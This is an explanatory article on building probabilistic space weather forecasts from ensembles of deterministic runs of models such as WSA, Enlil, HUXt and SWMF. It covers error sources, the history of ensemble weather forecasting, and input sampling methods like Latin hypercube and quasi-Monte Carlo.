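# Probabilistic space weather forecasts from ensembles of deterministic model runs

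## Space weather and the models that forecast it

Space weather is the changing conditions on the Sun, in the space between the Sun and Earth, and in Earth's magnetosphere and upper atmosphere that affect people and their equipment. Forecasters predict much of it with physics-based computer models. Most of these models return one answer for each set of inputs. For example, a model might predict that an eruption from the Sun will reach Earth at 14:00 on Thursday, but not how likely it is to arrive six hours earlier or miss. To get a probability, forecasters can run the model many times, varying the inputs within their uncertainty, and look at the spread of answers from this set of runs, called an ensemble. Space weather forecasters adopted ensembles much later than ordinary weather forecasters, who have relied on them for decades.

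Severe space weather disrupts satellites, navigation systems, radio links, power grids and railways, and it exposes astronauts and people on high-altitude flights to radiation, as Gyeltshen, Barnard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Coronal Mass Ejections Arrive Differently*. They cite a 2019 estimate by Oughton and colleagues that electricity failures alone could cost the United Kingdom £16 billion in one extreme event with no forecasts, £3 billion with forecasts of the quality available then, and £0.9 billion with better ones.

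### From the Sun to the ground

The path starts at the photosphere, the Sun's visible surface. Telescopes measure the magnetic field across it to produce a map called a magnetogram. Most forecasting models use maps from the Global Oscillation Network Group (GONG), a network of ground-based solar telescopes. Only half of the Sun faces Earth at any time, so assembling a map of the full sphere from Earth takes one solar rotation, about 27 days, and part of the map is always out of date.

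The corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, lies above the photosphere. The solar wind flows out of it as a stream of magnetized plasma (gas so hot that its atoms have split into ions and electrons). The wind's speed depends on the magnetic field underneath. The *Solar Wind* page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Space Weather Prediction Center gives 500 to 800 km/s for wind from coronal holes, regions where the field lines run out into space instead of looping back to the surface. Slow wind, at about 400 km/s, is more common near Earth's orbit. Because the Sun rotates, fast wind runs into slow wind ahead of it, and the dense, strongly magnetized region where they meet can disturb Earth without any eruption.

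Earth is 150 million km from the Sun. The solar wind takes 4.3 days to travel that distance at 400 km/s and about three days at 600 km/s, while the fastest streams take a little over two. Three to five days is a reasonable estimate for the ambient wind, which is the background flow without eruptions.

The worst storms come from coronal mass ejections (CMEs), eruptions that throw billions of tons of plasma and magnetic field off the Sun. Their speeds range from under 250 km/s to nearly 3,000 km/s, according to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Coronal Mass Ejections* page. The fastest reach Earth in 15 to 18 hours, but most take between one and five days. The ambient solar wind speeds up slow CMEs and slows fast ones, so forecasters who get the wind wrong will also get the arrival time wrong, even if they describe the eruption perfectly.

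There are very few routine measurements of the plasma between the corona and L1, a point about 1.5 million km sunward of Earth where spacecraft can keep station. NOAA's SOLAR-1 spacecraft has been the main source of solar wind data at L1 since June 2026, with the older Advanced Composition Explorer (ACE) as backup (NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, *Solar Wind Data and Display Changes*, 2026). The plasma takes another 15 to 60 minutes to travel from L1 to Earth, so a forecast that waits for a direct measurement can give no more warning than that.

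Earth's magnetic field forms a region in the solar wind called the magnetosphere. How much energy enters it depends heavily on the direction of the wind's magnetic field. On the side of Earth facing the Sun, a southward field runs opposite to Earth's, and the two can join in a process called reconnection. da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues (2026), in *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios*, express the rate as the wind speed multiplied by the southward part of its field. A fast CME with a northward field may therefore have much less effect than a slower one whose field points south for hours.

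Once inside, the energy causes different problems in different regions. In the radiation belts, where Earth's magnetic field traps energetic particles, the number of fast electrons can rise and damage satellites. Changes in the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, disrupt radio communication and GPS. The thermosphere, the thin neutral gas at the same heights, becomes denser at a given altitude when it heats up, which increases drag on low-flying satellites. On the ground, the changing magnetic field induces an electric field, which drives geomagnetically induced currents through long conductors such as power lines. These currents can damage a power grid.

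### Putting a number on a storm

Forecasters mostly describe storms with geomagnetic indices, each of which reduces readings from ground magnetometers to a single number. *Perturbed Input Ensemble Modeling With the Space Weather Modeling Framework* (Morley, Welling and Woodroffe, 2018) gives a usable account of the main indices.

Kp measures global geomagnetic activity over three-hour periods. It runs from 0 to 9 in steps of a third, so 8− means 7⅔. The scale is nearly logarithmic, so a single Kp value can cover a wide range of disturbance. Dst tracks the ring current, a flow of charged particles around Earth that strengthens during a storm and weakens the magnetic field at the surface. It has one value per hour, in nanoteslas (nT), and more negative values mean stronger storms. Sym-H is essentially Dst at one-minute intervals.

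The indices can give different measures of a storm's severity. On 5 April 2010 Kp reached 8−, near the top of its scale, while Dst fell only to −73 nT, which is moderate.

Power grid operators care about something more local, the rate of change of the ground magnetic field at a given place, or dB/dt. Morley and colleagues compute it from the northward and eastward parts of the field, $B_N$ and $B_E$:

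$$\frac{dB_H}{dt} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{dB_N}{dt}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{dB_E}{dt}\right)^2}$$

The subscript H stands for horizontal. A large but steady disturbance gives a dB/dt of zero, and it is the change that induces currents.

### The chain of models

The operational forecasting chain divides the path among several models, with the output of one becoming an input to the next. A boundary condition is the set of values a model receives along the edge of its region throughout a run. An initial condition is the state of everything inside the region when the run begins.

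Solar wind forecasts depend far more on the boundary condition near the Sun than on the initial condition. The wind at that boundary already moves faster than any wave that could travel back through it, so information flows only outward. Sokolov and Gombosi (2025) point out in *Physics-Based Forecasting of Tomorrow's Solar Wind at 1 AU* that about five days of boundary values fully determine the wind between the Sun and Earth, because the wind present at the start of the run has by then moved past Earth.

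**WSA.** The Wang-Sheeley-Arge model covers the corona. Its input is a magnetogram of the full Sun, and its output is a map of wind speed and magnetic polarity on a sphere around the Sun. It first extends the measured field outward to 2.5 solar radii on the assumption that no electric currents flow in between, and a second field model carries the result further out, to 21.5 solar radii in the version that feeds the forecasting models below. WSA then traces each open field line back down to its footpoint on the photosphere and works out two quantities. One is the expansion factor $f_s$, which describes how much the field spreads out on the way up. The other is $\theta_b$, the angle in degrees between the footpoint and the nearest edge of its coronal hole. The version that da Silva and colleagues use turns these into a speed in km/s with an empirical formula:

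$$V = 285 + \frac{625}{(1+f_s)^{2/9}}\left(1 - 0.8\,e^{-(\theta_b/2)^2}\right)^3$$

For a field line with $f_s = 4$, the formula gives about 720 km/s if the footpoint lies 5 degrees inside the hole and about 440 km/s if it lies 2 degrees inside. A small error in the modeled edge of a hole can therefore change the forecast from fast wind to slow wind.

WSA needs little computing time because it solves for a static magnetic field and does not step a simulation through time. Da Silva and colleagues could therefore run it on four maps a day, each in 12 versions, to cover 2010 to 2020.

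**Enlil** simulates the solar wind in three dimensions, outward from 21.5 solar radii, a tenth of the way to Earth. It is a magnetohydrodynamic (MHD) model, meaning that it treats plasma as a single electrically conducting fluid that moves together with its magnetic field. It divides space into cells and, at each time step, solves the conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy in each cell, along with an equation for the magnetic field.

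Enlil's inner boundary condition is the WSA speed map, which rotates with the Sun. When a CME erupts, forecasters estimate its timing, direction, speed and width from images taken by coronagraphs, telescopes that block out the bright solar disk. They then insert a CME with those properties at the boundary, using a simple cone for its shape. Enlil computes the density and speed of the solar wind throughout the inner solar system, which forecasters use to predict when the CME will reach Earth, how strong it will be and how long it will last. According to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *WSA-Enlil Solar Wind Prediction* page, this provides one to four days' warning. The UK Met Office also runs WSA and Enlil.

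An operational run simulates 20 days. The first ten fill the region with background wind, recent CMEs enter during the next five, and the last five are the forecast. Millward (2025), in *Operational Models*, gives the running time as 1.5 hours on 32 processors, which comes to 48 processor hours.

WSA-Enlil can predict when a CME will arrive. But because the cone CME has no magnetic structure of its own, the model provides little information about whether the field inside will point south, which largely determines how severe the storm will be.

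**HUXt** (Heliospheric Upwind eXtrapolation with time dependence) covers the same stretch of space as Enlil and takes the same two inputs, WSA wind speeds and cone CMEs. It returns only the wind speed and the arrival of any CME, because it leaves out the magnetic field and follows the flow along one dimension, straight out from the Sun. These simplifications make it much faster than a full MHD model. Gyeltshen and colleagues quote 0.05 seconds on a modest desktop processor for 27 simulated days, compared with 30 to 60 minutes on a graphics processor for a full MHD model.

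The **Space Weather Modeling Framework (SWMF)**, from the University of Michigan, is a set of models that users can couple in different ways. For near-Earth space, NOAA runs a configuration called Geospace, which couples an MHD model of the whole magnetosphere to two other models. The Rice Convection Model handles the inner magnetosphere, including the ring current, and the Ridley Ionosphere Model computes the electric fields and currents in the ionosphere. The simulated region extends from near Earth's surface to 32 Earth radii toward the Sun and 120 Earth radii down the magnetic tail. The inputs are the speed, density, temperature and magnetic field of the solar wind at L1, plus the Sun's radio brightness as a stand-in for its ultraviolet output. The outputs include Kp, Dst and maps of the magnetic disturbance on the ground.

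This part of the chain requires the most computation. Morley and colleagues needed about 2,500 core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour) to simulate a storm of a little over a day, so running the simulation in real time would take more than 80 cores. A run probably requires more computation now, because a 2021 upgrade increased the grid from about 1 million cells to 1.9 million, according to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Geospace Model Version 2.0 Begins Operations in Support of Power Grids* (2021).

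The same announcement promised grid operators time to protect their systems, but Sokolov and Gombosi consider the warning time too short for practical use. Geospace starts from L1 data and can forecast no more than an hour ahead, so they argue that the forecast has already expired by the time a warning goes out. Whether the warning is useful depends largely on how quickly a particular operator can act. A longer warning requires driving the magnetosphere model with a predicted solar wind, which adds all the uncertainty of the models closer to the Sun.

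NOAA forecasts the upper atmosphere with WAM-IPE (Whole Atmosphere Model and Ionosphere Plasmasphere Electrodynamics). The model also starts from L1 measurements. It predicts the density and winds of the thermosphere, which affect satellite drag, and the electron density of the ionosphere, which affects radio and GPS signals. Millward lists WAM-IPE, WSA-Enlil and Geospace as three large models that run on the National Weather Service's supercomputer.

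Radiation-belt forecasts can require much less computing. A typical model of the electrons at geosynchronous orbit, where many communications satellites sit, uses the current solar wind and the latest estimate of the electron flux (how many electrons pass through a given area per second) to compute the flux one time step later. NOAA's Relativistic Electron Forecast Model uses solar wind data from ACE and electron counts from NOAA's GOES weather satellites. It is not one of the three models that need the supercomputer.

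### One run and many

A deterministic model always returns the same single output for the same inputs. WSA, Enlil, HUXt and SWMF are all deterministic. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for an event, such as a 30% chance that Kp reaches 7 tomorrow, or a full distribution for a quantity, such as a CME's arrival time.

An ensemble is a set of model runs for the same forecast that differ in their inputs, their parameters or the model itself. Each run is called a member. The unperturbed run uses the best estimates of the inputs. It is the run a forecaster would make without an ensemble, and the other runs are compared with it.

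To study the April 2010 storm, Morley and colleagues made 40 altered versions of the solar wind that ACE had measured at L1, each a plausible account of what might actually have struck Earth. They ran SWMF once on each version, which gave an ensemble of 40 members, and once on the original measurements, which was the unperturbed run. Each run took 2,500 core hours, so all 41 took roughly 100,000. HUXt could simulate 27 days of solar wind 41 times in about two seconds.

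## Why one run of a deterministic model gives no probability

A deterministic model is a function:

$$Y = f(X)$$

X stands for the model's inputs, which for a CME are its speed, direction and width, and the solar wind ahead of it. Y is the quantity to be forecast, such as the arrival time. Forecasters know only a range of values for X, some more plausible than others, so X has a probability distribution. The model gives a value of Y for each value of X, so Y has a distribution too. One run at the best estimate of X gives a single value from that distribution, but doesn't show how wide the distribution is or how much of it lies on either side of that value.

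### A CME at three speeds

Suppose a CME travels the 150 million km to Earth at a constant speed. The best estimate of the speed is 500 km/s, but 450 and 550 km/s are just as likely.

| Speed | Travel time | Compared with the middle run | Arrives within 80 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 km/s | 92.6 hours | 9.3 hours later | No |
| 500 km/s | 83.3 hours | | No |
| 550 km/s | 75.8 hours | 7.6 hours earlier | Yes |

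Symmetric errors in speed produce asymmetric errors in arrival time, because travel time is distance divided by speed, and a 50 km/s change alters the travel time of a slow CME more than that of a fast one. One speed in three brings the CME to Earth within 80 hours, so the probability is one third. A forecaster with only the middle run would answer "no" and would not know that an extra 21 km/s would change the answer.

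The three travel times average 83.9 hours, about half an hour more than the middle run. The gap comes from the curvature of the function. If X has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for modest errors

$$E[f(X)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$$

The second term vanishes when f is a straight line. Otherwise the run at the average input does not give the average output.

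A single run with the best-estimate inputs need not give the most likely output or the mean. Suppose the CME's speed follows a bell curve centered on 500 km/s with a standard deviation of 50 km/s. The most likely arrival time is then 81.7 hours, because a given change in speed shifts the arrival time less at higher speeds, and the mean is about 84.2 hours. The unperturbed run gives 83.3 hours, which is the median only because a faster CME always arrives sooner in this simple model. Errors in direction can all delay the arrival. If the best estimate points a CME with a rounded front straight at Earth through a uniform wind, an error to either side means that a lagging part of the front hits instead, so the unperturbed run gives the earliest arrival in the distribution.

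### When a straight line is good enough

Linear error propagation is a shortcut that avoids most of the runs. It treats the model as a straight line across the plausible inputs and multiplies the input error by the slope:

$$\sigma_Y \approx |f'(\mu)|\,\sigma_X$$

In the CME example, the slope at 500 km/s is ten minutes of arrival time per km/s, so a speed error of 50 km/s gives an estimated arrival error of 8.3 hours. The actual error is 9.3 hours if the CME is slower than assumed and 7.6 hours if it is faster. The estimate is close enough for many purposes, and a couple of runs are enough to estimate the slope.

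The shortcut fails when the slope changes a lot within the range of plausible inputs. For example, for a field line with an expansion factor of 4 and a footpoint 3.5 ± 1.5 degrees inside its coronal hole, the WSA speed formula given earlier gives 675 km/s at the best estimate, 439 km/s at 2 degrees and 720 km/s at 5 degrees. Linear propagation gives 675 ± 119 km/s. The top of that range, 794 km/s, is faster than the formula allows for this field line at any distance from the edge, and the bottom, 556 km/s, is more than 100 km/s faster than the formula's value at 2 degrees.

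Linear error propagation works even less well for outcomes with a threshold, such as whether a CME hits Earth or a transformer overheats. The slope of a yes-or-no outcome is zero everywhere except at the jump, so linear propagation from a best estimate on one side of the jump gives an uncertainty of zero. The possible outcomes can also split into two groups. If 60% of the plausible CME directions lead to a hit and 40% to a miss, there is no sensible average arrival time for the whole set, and the forecaster needs to give the chance of a hit separately from the timing.

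### Where forecast errors come from

Uncertain inputs are only one reason why a forecast goes wrong. A fuller version of the equation is

$$Y_{\text{true}} = f(X, \theta) + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's set of internal parameters, $\delta$ is structural error, and $\varepsilon$ is the effect of variation too small for the model to represent.

**Inputs** are the values that change from one forecast to the next, such as the magnetogram or the speed of today's CME. An ensemble that varies the inputs shows how input errors affect the forecast, if the forecaster varies the right inputs by realistic amounts.

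**Parameters**, such as the numbers 285, 625 and 0.8 in the WSA formula, stay the same between forecasts. An ensemble that varies only the inputs uses the same parameters in every member, so its spread doesn't reflect errors in their values. In principle, this is easy to fix by treating the parameters as extra inputs and varying them too.

**Structural error** comes from missing or simplified physics and would remain even with perfect inputs. For example, Enlil's cone CME has no magnetic field of its own, and changing its speed or width doesn't add one. All the ensemble members share this fault, so their forecasts can agree closely and still be wrong. Running several different models helps to the extent that their faults differ. Bouttier (2025) points out in the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The ensemble forecasting* that most modeling errors are unknown by definition, so forecasters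 lack the information needed to simulate them.

**Unresolved variation** is real variation on scales smaller than a grid cell. *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate* (Palmer, 1999) explains that it matters for the atmosphere because there is no clean gap between the scales a weather model resolves and those it does not, so small-scale errors spread upward into the large-scale flow. Weather centers represent some of this variation by adding random terms to the equations while the model runs. Varying the inputs is not a substitute for these terms.

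These classes can overlap because forecasters often use one model to measure the inputs to another. For example, an analyst has to assume a shape for a CME to estimate its speed from coronagraph images. In *Ensemble Modeling and Data Assimilation within the Enlil Solar Wind Model*, De Koning (2019) fixed the shape of one CME, and the error in its speed seemed to be about ±25 km/s. When De Koning let the front be flatter or rounder, the error grew to about ±125 km/s. For a CME traveling at a constant 750 km/s, that increase widens the arrival window from 4 hours to 19.

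An ensemble can be much too narrow without looking wrong. *Ensemble modeling of Coronal Mass Ejection dynamics and forecasts at 1 AU* (2026) describes an ensemble based on a simplified model that treats a CME as a rope of twisted magnetic field. Varying the inputs by ±20% gave a spread in arrival time of 2.4 hours for the fastest event and 7.7 hours for the slowest. Real arrival-time uncertainty is around 10 hours, according to a 2019 review by Vourlidas and colleagues. The inputs had to vary by ±25% for slow events and by up to ±40% for fast ones to produce a 10-hour spread.

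Widening the input ranges in this way corrects the ensemble's spread but doesn't identify the source of the error. The inputs may really be that uncertain. But if some of the missing spread comes from errors in the model itself, the larger input changes are compensating for missing physics, and there is no particular reason to expect the same percentage to work for the next CME.

The shape of the input distribution also affects the forecast. Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models*, stress that the model maps whatever input distribution the forecaster assumes into a distribution of outputs, so a poor assumption produces a misleading forecast. Adding ensemble members doesn't correct this, because it only estimates the misleading forecast more precisely.

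### How weather forecasters came to ensembles

Meteorologists developed ensembles to deal with a different problem, the growth of tiny errors in the starting state. Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, traces this concern to the early 1950s, when computer forecasts had just begun to work and Eric Eady objected to treating the future as fixed by an initial state that nobody knew exactly. In 1963 Edward Lorenz published three simple equations with no randomness in them, and showed that solutions with almost identical starting points diverged from each other, which is called chaos.

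While an error is small, it grows roughly exponentially in a chaotic system:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days. *Uncertainty and Ensemble Forecast* (Du, 2007) shows how large the errors can become, using two 16-day forecasts from the main US global weather model that started six hours apart. One put a strong low-pressure trough over the US East Coast, and the other put it over the West Coast, more than 3,000 km away.

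How fast errors grow also depends on the state of the atmosphere. Palmer illustrates this with Lorenz's equations, in which a small cloud of starting points stays compact if it starts in one region but scatters widely if it starts in another. The average error of past forecasts therefore isn't a good guide to the error of today's forecast, and forecasters need to know whether today's weather is predictable.

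Edward Epstein gave the problem a mathematical form in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). Epstein kept the laws of the atmosphere deterministic and made the initial state probabilistic. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of the atmosphere and $\rho(\mathbf{x},t)$ is the probability density over possible states, then

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \cdot (\dot{\mathbf{x}}\,\rho)$$

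The same kind of equation describes mass in a moving fluid. Probability moves from state to state according to the model's equations, and the total stays at one. In a small test system, Epstein's method gave significantly smaller mean square errors than deterministic forecasts. That fits the arithmetic above, since the mean of a distribution minimizes the expected squared error and a single run generally doesn't return the mean.

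Nobody could solve the equation for a real weather model. Even an approximation that tracks only means, variances and covariances needs a number of equations that grows with the square of the number of variables, according to lecture slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A model with ten million variables, the figure Palmer gave in 1999, would need about 50 trillion equations.

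In 1974, Cecil Leith published a practical substitute, which was to draw a few slightly different initial states at random, run the ordinary model from each, and use the results as a sample of the distribution. Du reports that Leith found eight runs could be enough to estimate the mean well, though the variance might need more. The US weather service and ECMWF both began running ensembles operationally in December 1992.

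### Hurricanes and tsunamis

Space weather forecasters could borrow this method, but first they had to find out whether they had the same problem. In *CME Ensemble Forecasting*, Pizzo, de Koning and colleagues (2014) asked whether a CME travelling to Earth behaves more like terrestrial weather, which is chaotic, or like a tsunami. According to a 2016 article in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, simple physics governs how a tsunami crosses an ocean, and local conditions hardly affect it. Scientists can therefore run the simulations in advance and look up the arrival time when an earthquake strikes.

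The full study, *Theoretical basis for operational ensemble forecasting of coronal mass ejections*, appeared in 2015. In one experiment, Pizzo and colleagues used Enlil to launch three ensembles of 21 simulated cone CMEs each into a uniform solar wind of 350 km/s. The CMEs had speeds from 300 to 2,000 km/s and a range of widths and directions. The researchers plotted the travel time of each CME against the jumps in speed, density, temperature and pressure at its front when it reached Earth's distance from the Sun. The points lay along smooth curves, whereas the researchers would have expected them to clump if the system were chaotic.

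One plot looked suspicious because the jump in density stopped rising at about 25 particles per cubic centimeter, however strong the CME was. But the jump in pressure kept rising smoothly, and Pizzo and colleagues concluded that shock heating was limiting the density. The results remained regular when they sent CMEs into a wind with a dense stream in it, aiming first at the middle of the stream and then up to 20 degrees to either side.

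De Koning, a co-author, explains that small disturbances have little opportunity to grow into large ones because a CME moves far faster than waves can travel through the surrounding plasma, and its own momentum dominates its motion.

This is good evidence about Enlil but somewhat weaker evidence about the Sun. The simulated CMEs had no internal magnetic field, so the study covers properties of the front, such as its arrival time, but not the strength of the storm. The 2014 conclusion was also specifically about single CMEs, and during active periods the Sun often sends out several that collide. Finally, Enlil cannot resolve turbulence, so its runs can't show whether turbulence matters.

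Pizzo and colleagues concluded from the smooth response that the way to improve arrival forecasts is to work on better inputs before better propagation models. It does follow that better inputs would help. If errors don't amplify, halving the error in the inputs roughly halves the resulting error in the forecast, a much larger improvement than weather forecasters get. But putting inputs ahead of models also assumes that Enlil's structural error is small, since a model can respond smoothly to its inputs and still be wrong by the same six hours every time.

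The Eos article reports that the background wind, one of those inputs, had the least effect on the fastest CMEs. It still mattered for the extreme CME of 23 July 2012, which traveled as far as Earth's orbit in under 21 hours. Simulations in De Koning's project could not reproduce that CME's arrival time from realistic CME properties without a realistic background wind.

### Designing an ensemble for a driven system

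The magnetosphere also depends heavily on its drivers, the outside conditions that force it, such as the solar wind. Two runs with the same solar wind and slightly different starting states will usually produce similar storms, but two runs with different solar wind may not. Most of the spread in an ensemble of magnetosphere runs comes from the drivers.

Weather centers often choose initial perturbations that grow as quickly as possible, because random ones tend to leave the members too close together. A solar wind model, however, has little growth of that kind, and its initial state hardly matters, so the ensemble has to vary the boundary values over the whole run. The width of the output then depends directly on the width of the input distribution, which makes measuring the input errors as important as running the model.

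A smooth response also lets forecasters interpolate between runs. *Ensemble simulations of the 12 July 2012 Coronal Mass Ejection* (2022) uses the Pizzo result to justify building 77 ensemble members from the measurement errors in a CME's direction, speed and shape. An uncertainty of about 11 degrees in longitude widened the arrival window by three hours, and one of about 6 degrees in latitude widened it by two hours.

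Internal instability may still matter in parts of near-Earth space. The magnetosphere's long tail stores energy from the solar wind and releases it in bursts called substorms. The solar wind controls how much energy builds up, but when the tail releases it also depends on conditions there, which spacecraft sample at only a few points. Two nearly identical runs might therefore produce the same burst at different times. This would have little effect on Dst, which changes over hours, but a large effect on dB/dt at a particular substation.

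Turbulence raises a similar problem. Where the solar wind slides past the edge of the magnetosphere, the boundary can roll up into vortices, as wind raises waves on water. AGU (2017), a blog of the American Geophysical Union, reports that the vortices are 10,000 to 40,000 km in size and that fluctuations in the solar wind affect how quickly they grow. An ensemble with only a few smooth versions of the solar wind would leave out those fluctuations. For outputs like these, forecasters probably need to add small disturbances inside the simulated region as well as at its edge.

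### Human judgment and the case for ensembles

Forecasters issued probabilities before they had ensembles. Camporeale and colleagues note that most operational space weather centers relied on people to adjust the probability of an event based on experience. An experienced forecaster can account for things that no model includes. However, Camporeale and colleagues cite a 2017 check by Sharpe and Murray of the Met Office's geomagnetic storm and solar flare forecasts, which found that the forecasters struggled to beat a simple reference forecast and tended to give probabilities that were too high.

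Automatic methods weren't obviously better. In a 2016 comparison of eleven flare forecasting methods, also cited by Camporeale and colleagues, none did substantially better than climatology (the long-run average rate) for flares of class M, the second-highest class, and above. So human bias isn't the only difficulty. A physics-based ensemble adds a probability that anyone can trace to stated assumptions about the inputs, and correct when those assumptions turn out to be wrong.

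In *The importance of ensemble techniques for operational space weather forecasting*, Murray (2018) made the general case for adopting ensembles: they measure uncertainty and can make forecasts more accurate. Much of the evidence for greater accuracy comes from combining different models. For the 1995–96 Atlantic hurricane seasons, for example, an ensemble had 20% smaller errors in 48-hour forecasts than the best individual model. In solar flare forecasting, a combination of four methods performed better than each of them alone.

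That evidence supports the second reason less strongly. An average of several models can be an excellent single forecast and still give no probability. Du warns against keeping only the ensemble average and throwing away the spread as noise, and argues that the main purpose of an ensemble is to measure the uncertainty.

Murray found that space weather centers had made little progress on ensemble forecasting by 2018. NOAA still ran its Geospace, aurora and radio absorption models once per forecast. Flare forecasts gave a figure such as 10% without an uncertainty range, so it could have meant 10 ± 1% or a much wider range. Forecasts of CME arrival were the main exception. NOAA and the Met Office had both adapted their solar wind models to run several times with different CME speeds, locations and widths, which gave forecasters a range of arrival times.

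## Choosing the inputs to vary and drawing the samples

Building an ensemble around a deterministic model takes six steps:

1. List the inputs whose values are uncertain.
2. Give each one a probability distribution.
3. Work out which of them tend to be wrong together.
4. Draw one set of input values for each member.
5. Run the model once on each set.
6. Collect the outputs and treat them as a sample from the forecast distribution.

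The CME ensemble in *Ensemble modeling of Coronal Mass Ejection dynamics and forecasts at 1 AU* follows this pattern. The researchers varied 16 inputs to their flux-rope model, including the height at which the eruption starts, the strength of its magnetic field, and the speed and density of the surrounding wind. They gave each input a bell curve centered on the best estimate and cut off 20% above and below it. Then they drew 1,000 sets of values, ran the model on each from the Sun to Earth's distance, and recorded the CME's arrival time, speed, field strength and duration. Adding more members did not materially change the summary statistics.

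The cutoff keeps out implausible values, but it also limits what the ensemble can predict. If a CME would arrive by Thursday morning only in a wind at least 25% faster than the best estimate, and the cutoff excludes such speeds, no member will predict an arrival by then, however large the ensemble is.

### Inputs, physics and models

Ensembles differ in what changes from one member to the next.

| Type | What differs between members | What the spread represents | What it leaves out |
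|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed-input | The measurements and estimates supplied to one model | Errors in those inputs | Errors in parameters, and structural error |
| Perturbed-physics | Parameters or optional schemes inside one model | Doubt about parameter values and about which scheme to use | Input errors, and physics missing from every version |
| Multi-model | The model itself | Differences in how the models represent the physics | Errors that all the models share |

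*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) sets out much the same division in climate science. Forecasters can also combine the types. According to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), ECMWF's weather ensemble has an unperturbed run and 50 other members, which start from different initial states and include random terms of the kind described earlier.

Space weather forecasters have mostly perturbed inputs rather than the model physics. In slides for the National Academies workshop panel *Data Science and Analytics* (2022), Dan Welling called perturbed-physics ensembles the obvious next step for models of the magnetosphere. Sean Elvidge warned on the same panel that modelers often vary only some of the drivers, which makes the ensemble's spread artificially small.

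Multi-model ensembles are the only type that samples structural error, but their spread is harder to interpret. If three of five models predict that a CME will hit Earth, the chance of a hit isn't necessarily 60%, because the five models aren't a random sample of all possible models. They may also share a component. If five solar wind models all start from the same WSA speed map, its errors will affect all of them, and their agreement is little evidence that the map is right.

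Models can also differ for several reasons at once. *Ensemble Modeling with Data Assimilation Models* describes a system built from seven models of near-Earth space that each combine observations with a physics-based model. Their results differ because they use different data in different amounts, combine it by different methods and are based on different physics.

Each model may need its own perturbation scale. In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016), every model has nine ensemble members, which start from an observation plus random errors. The best size for those errors differed between models, and for a single model it changed by about a factor of two with lead time.

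### Inputs whose errors go together

Suppose errors in two inputs would each, on their own, give a CME's arrival time a standard deviation of 6 hours. If the model responds roughly in a straight line, the combined spread is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two effects. It comes to 8.5 hours if the errors are independent, 10.4 hours if $\rho = 0.5$, and 6 hours if $\rho = -0.5$. An ensemble that draws the inputs separately gives 8.5 hours in all three cases.

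Correlated errors are common because forecasters often derive several inputs from the same data. For example, an analyst who assumes the wrong shape for a CME can misjudge both its speed and its width when estimating them from the same images.

For inputs that follow bell curves, it's easy to include the correlation. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and set

$$x_1 = \mu_1 + \sigma_1 z_1, \qquad x_2 = \mu_2 + \sigma_2\left(\rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, z_2\right)$$

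Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the input errors. Another option is to record past errors and reuse them in complete sets, so that each speed error stays paired with the width error that occurred with it. Modelers who perturb solar wind measurements at L1 similarly resample past errors in blocks of time, which preserves how errors persist from one minute to the next.

Physical limits can also restrict which input values can be combined. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty Quantification for Background Solar Wind*, Jivani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2023) varied the inputs of AWSoM, an MHD model of the corona and solar wind that is part of SWMF. One input scales the strength of the magnetogram, and another sets how much wave energy enters the corona per unit of field strength. The product of these two inputs controls the total energy going into the wind, so the researchers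 drew pairs of values freely and discarded those whose product was too large.

### Ways of drawing the samples

The most obvious design is a **regular grid**, which runs every combination of several chosen values for each input. With $k$ values for each of $d$ inputs, a grid needs $k^d$ runs, so ten values for each of six inputs require a million. This exponential growth in runs with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. HUXt could finish a million 27-day runs in about 14 hours on one processor, but a million of the SWMF storm simulations described earlier would take 2.5 billion core hours. A grid is also inefficient because the million runs would test only ten different values of each input.

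**Plain Monte Carlo** sampling draws every member's inputs at random from their distributions. The error in an estimated average is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread and $N$ the number of members. This formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so Monte Carlo avoids the curse of dimensionality, but it converges slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Part of the problem is that random points form clumps and leave gaps. **Latin hypercube** sampling reduces this. For 20 members, it divides each input's distribution into 20 slices of equal probability, takes one value from each slice, and pairs up the values of different inputs at random. *High-Dimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Tensor Regression with Rank Determination and Adaptive Sampling* (2021) describes the usual way to program it, which is to spread points $u$ between 0 and 1 and convert each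 one with the inverse of the cumulative distribution:

$$x = F^{-1}(u)$$

If a CME's speed is 500 ± 50 km/s, $u = 0.9$ becomes 564 km/s. Latin hypercubes cover each input evenly but not each pair of inputs, so they work best when each input affects the output separately and help less when the output depends on particular combinations. Jivani and colleagues chose a variant that also spreads the points across combinations of inputs.

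**Quasi-Monte Carlo** replaces random numbers with a fixed sequence in which each new point falls into a gap left by earlier ones. A simple sequence for one input begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. For a smooth model with few inputs, the error shrinks almost in proportion to $1/N$, so halving it takes about twice as many runs, compared with four times as many for random sampling. The advantage tends to fade when there are many inputs or when the output jumps, as it does between a CME that hits Earth and one that misses.

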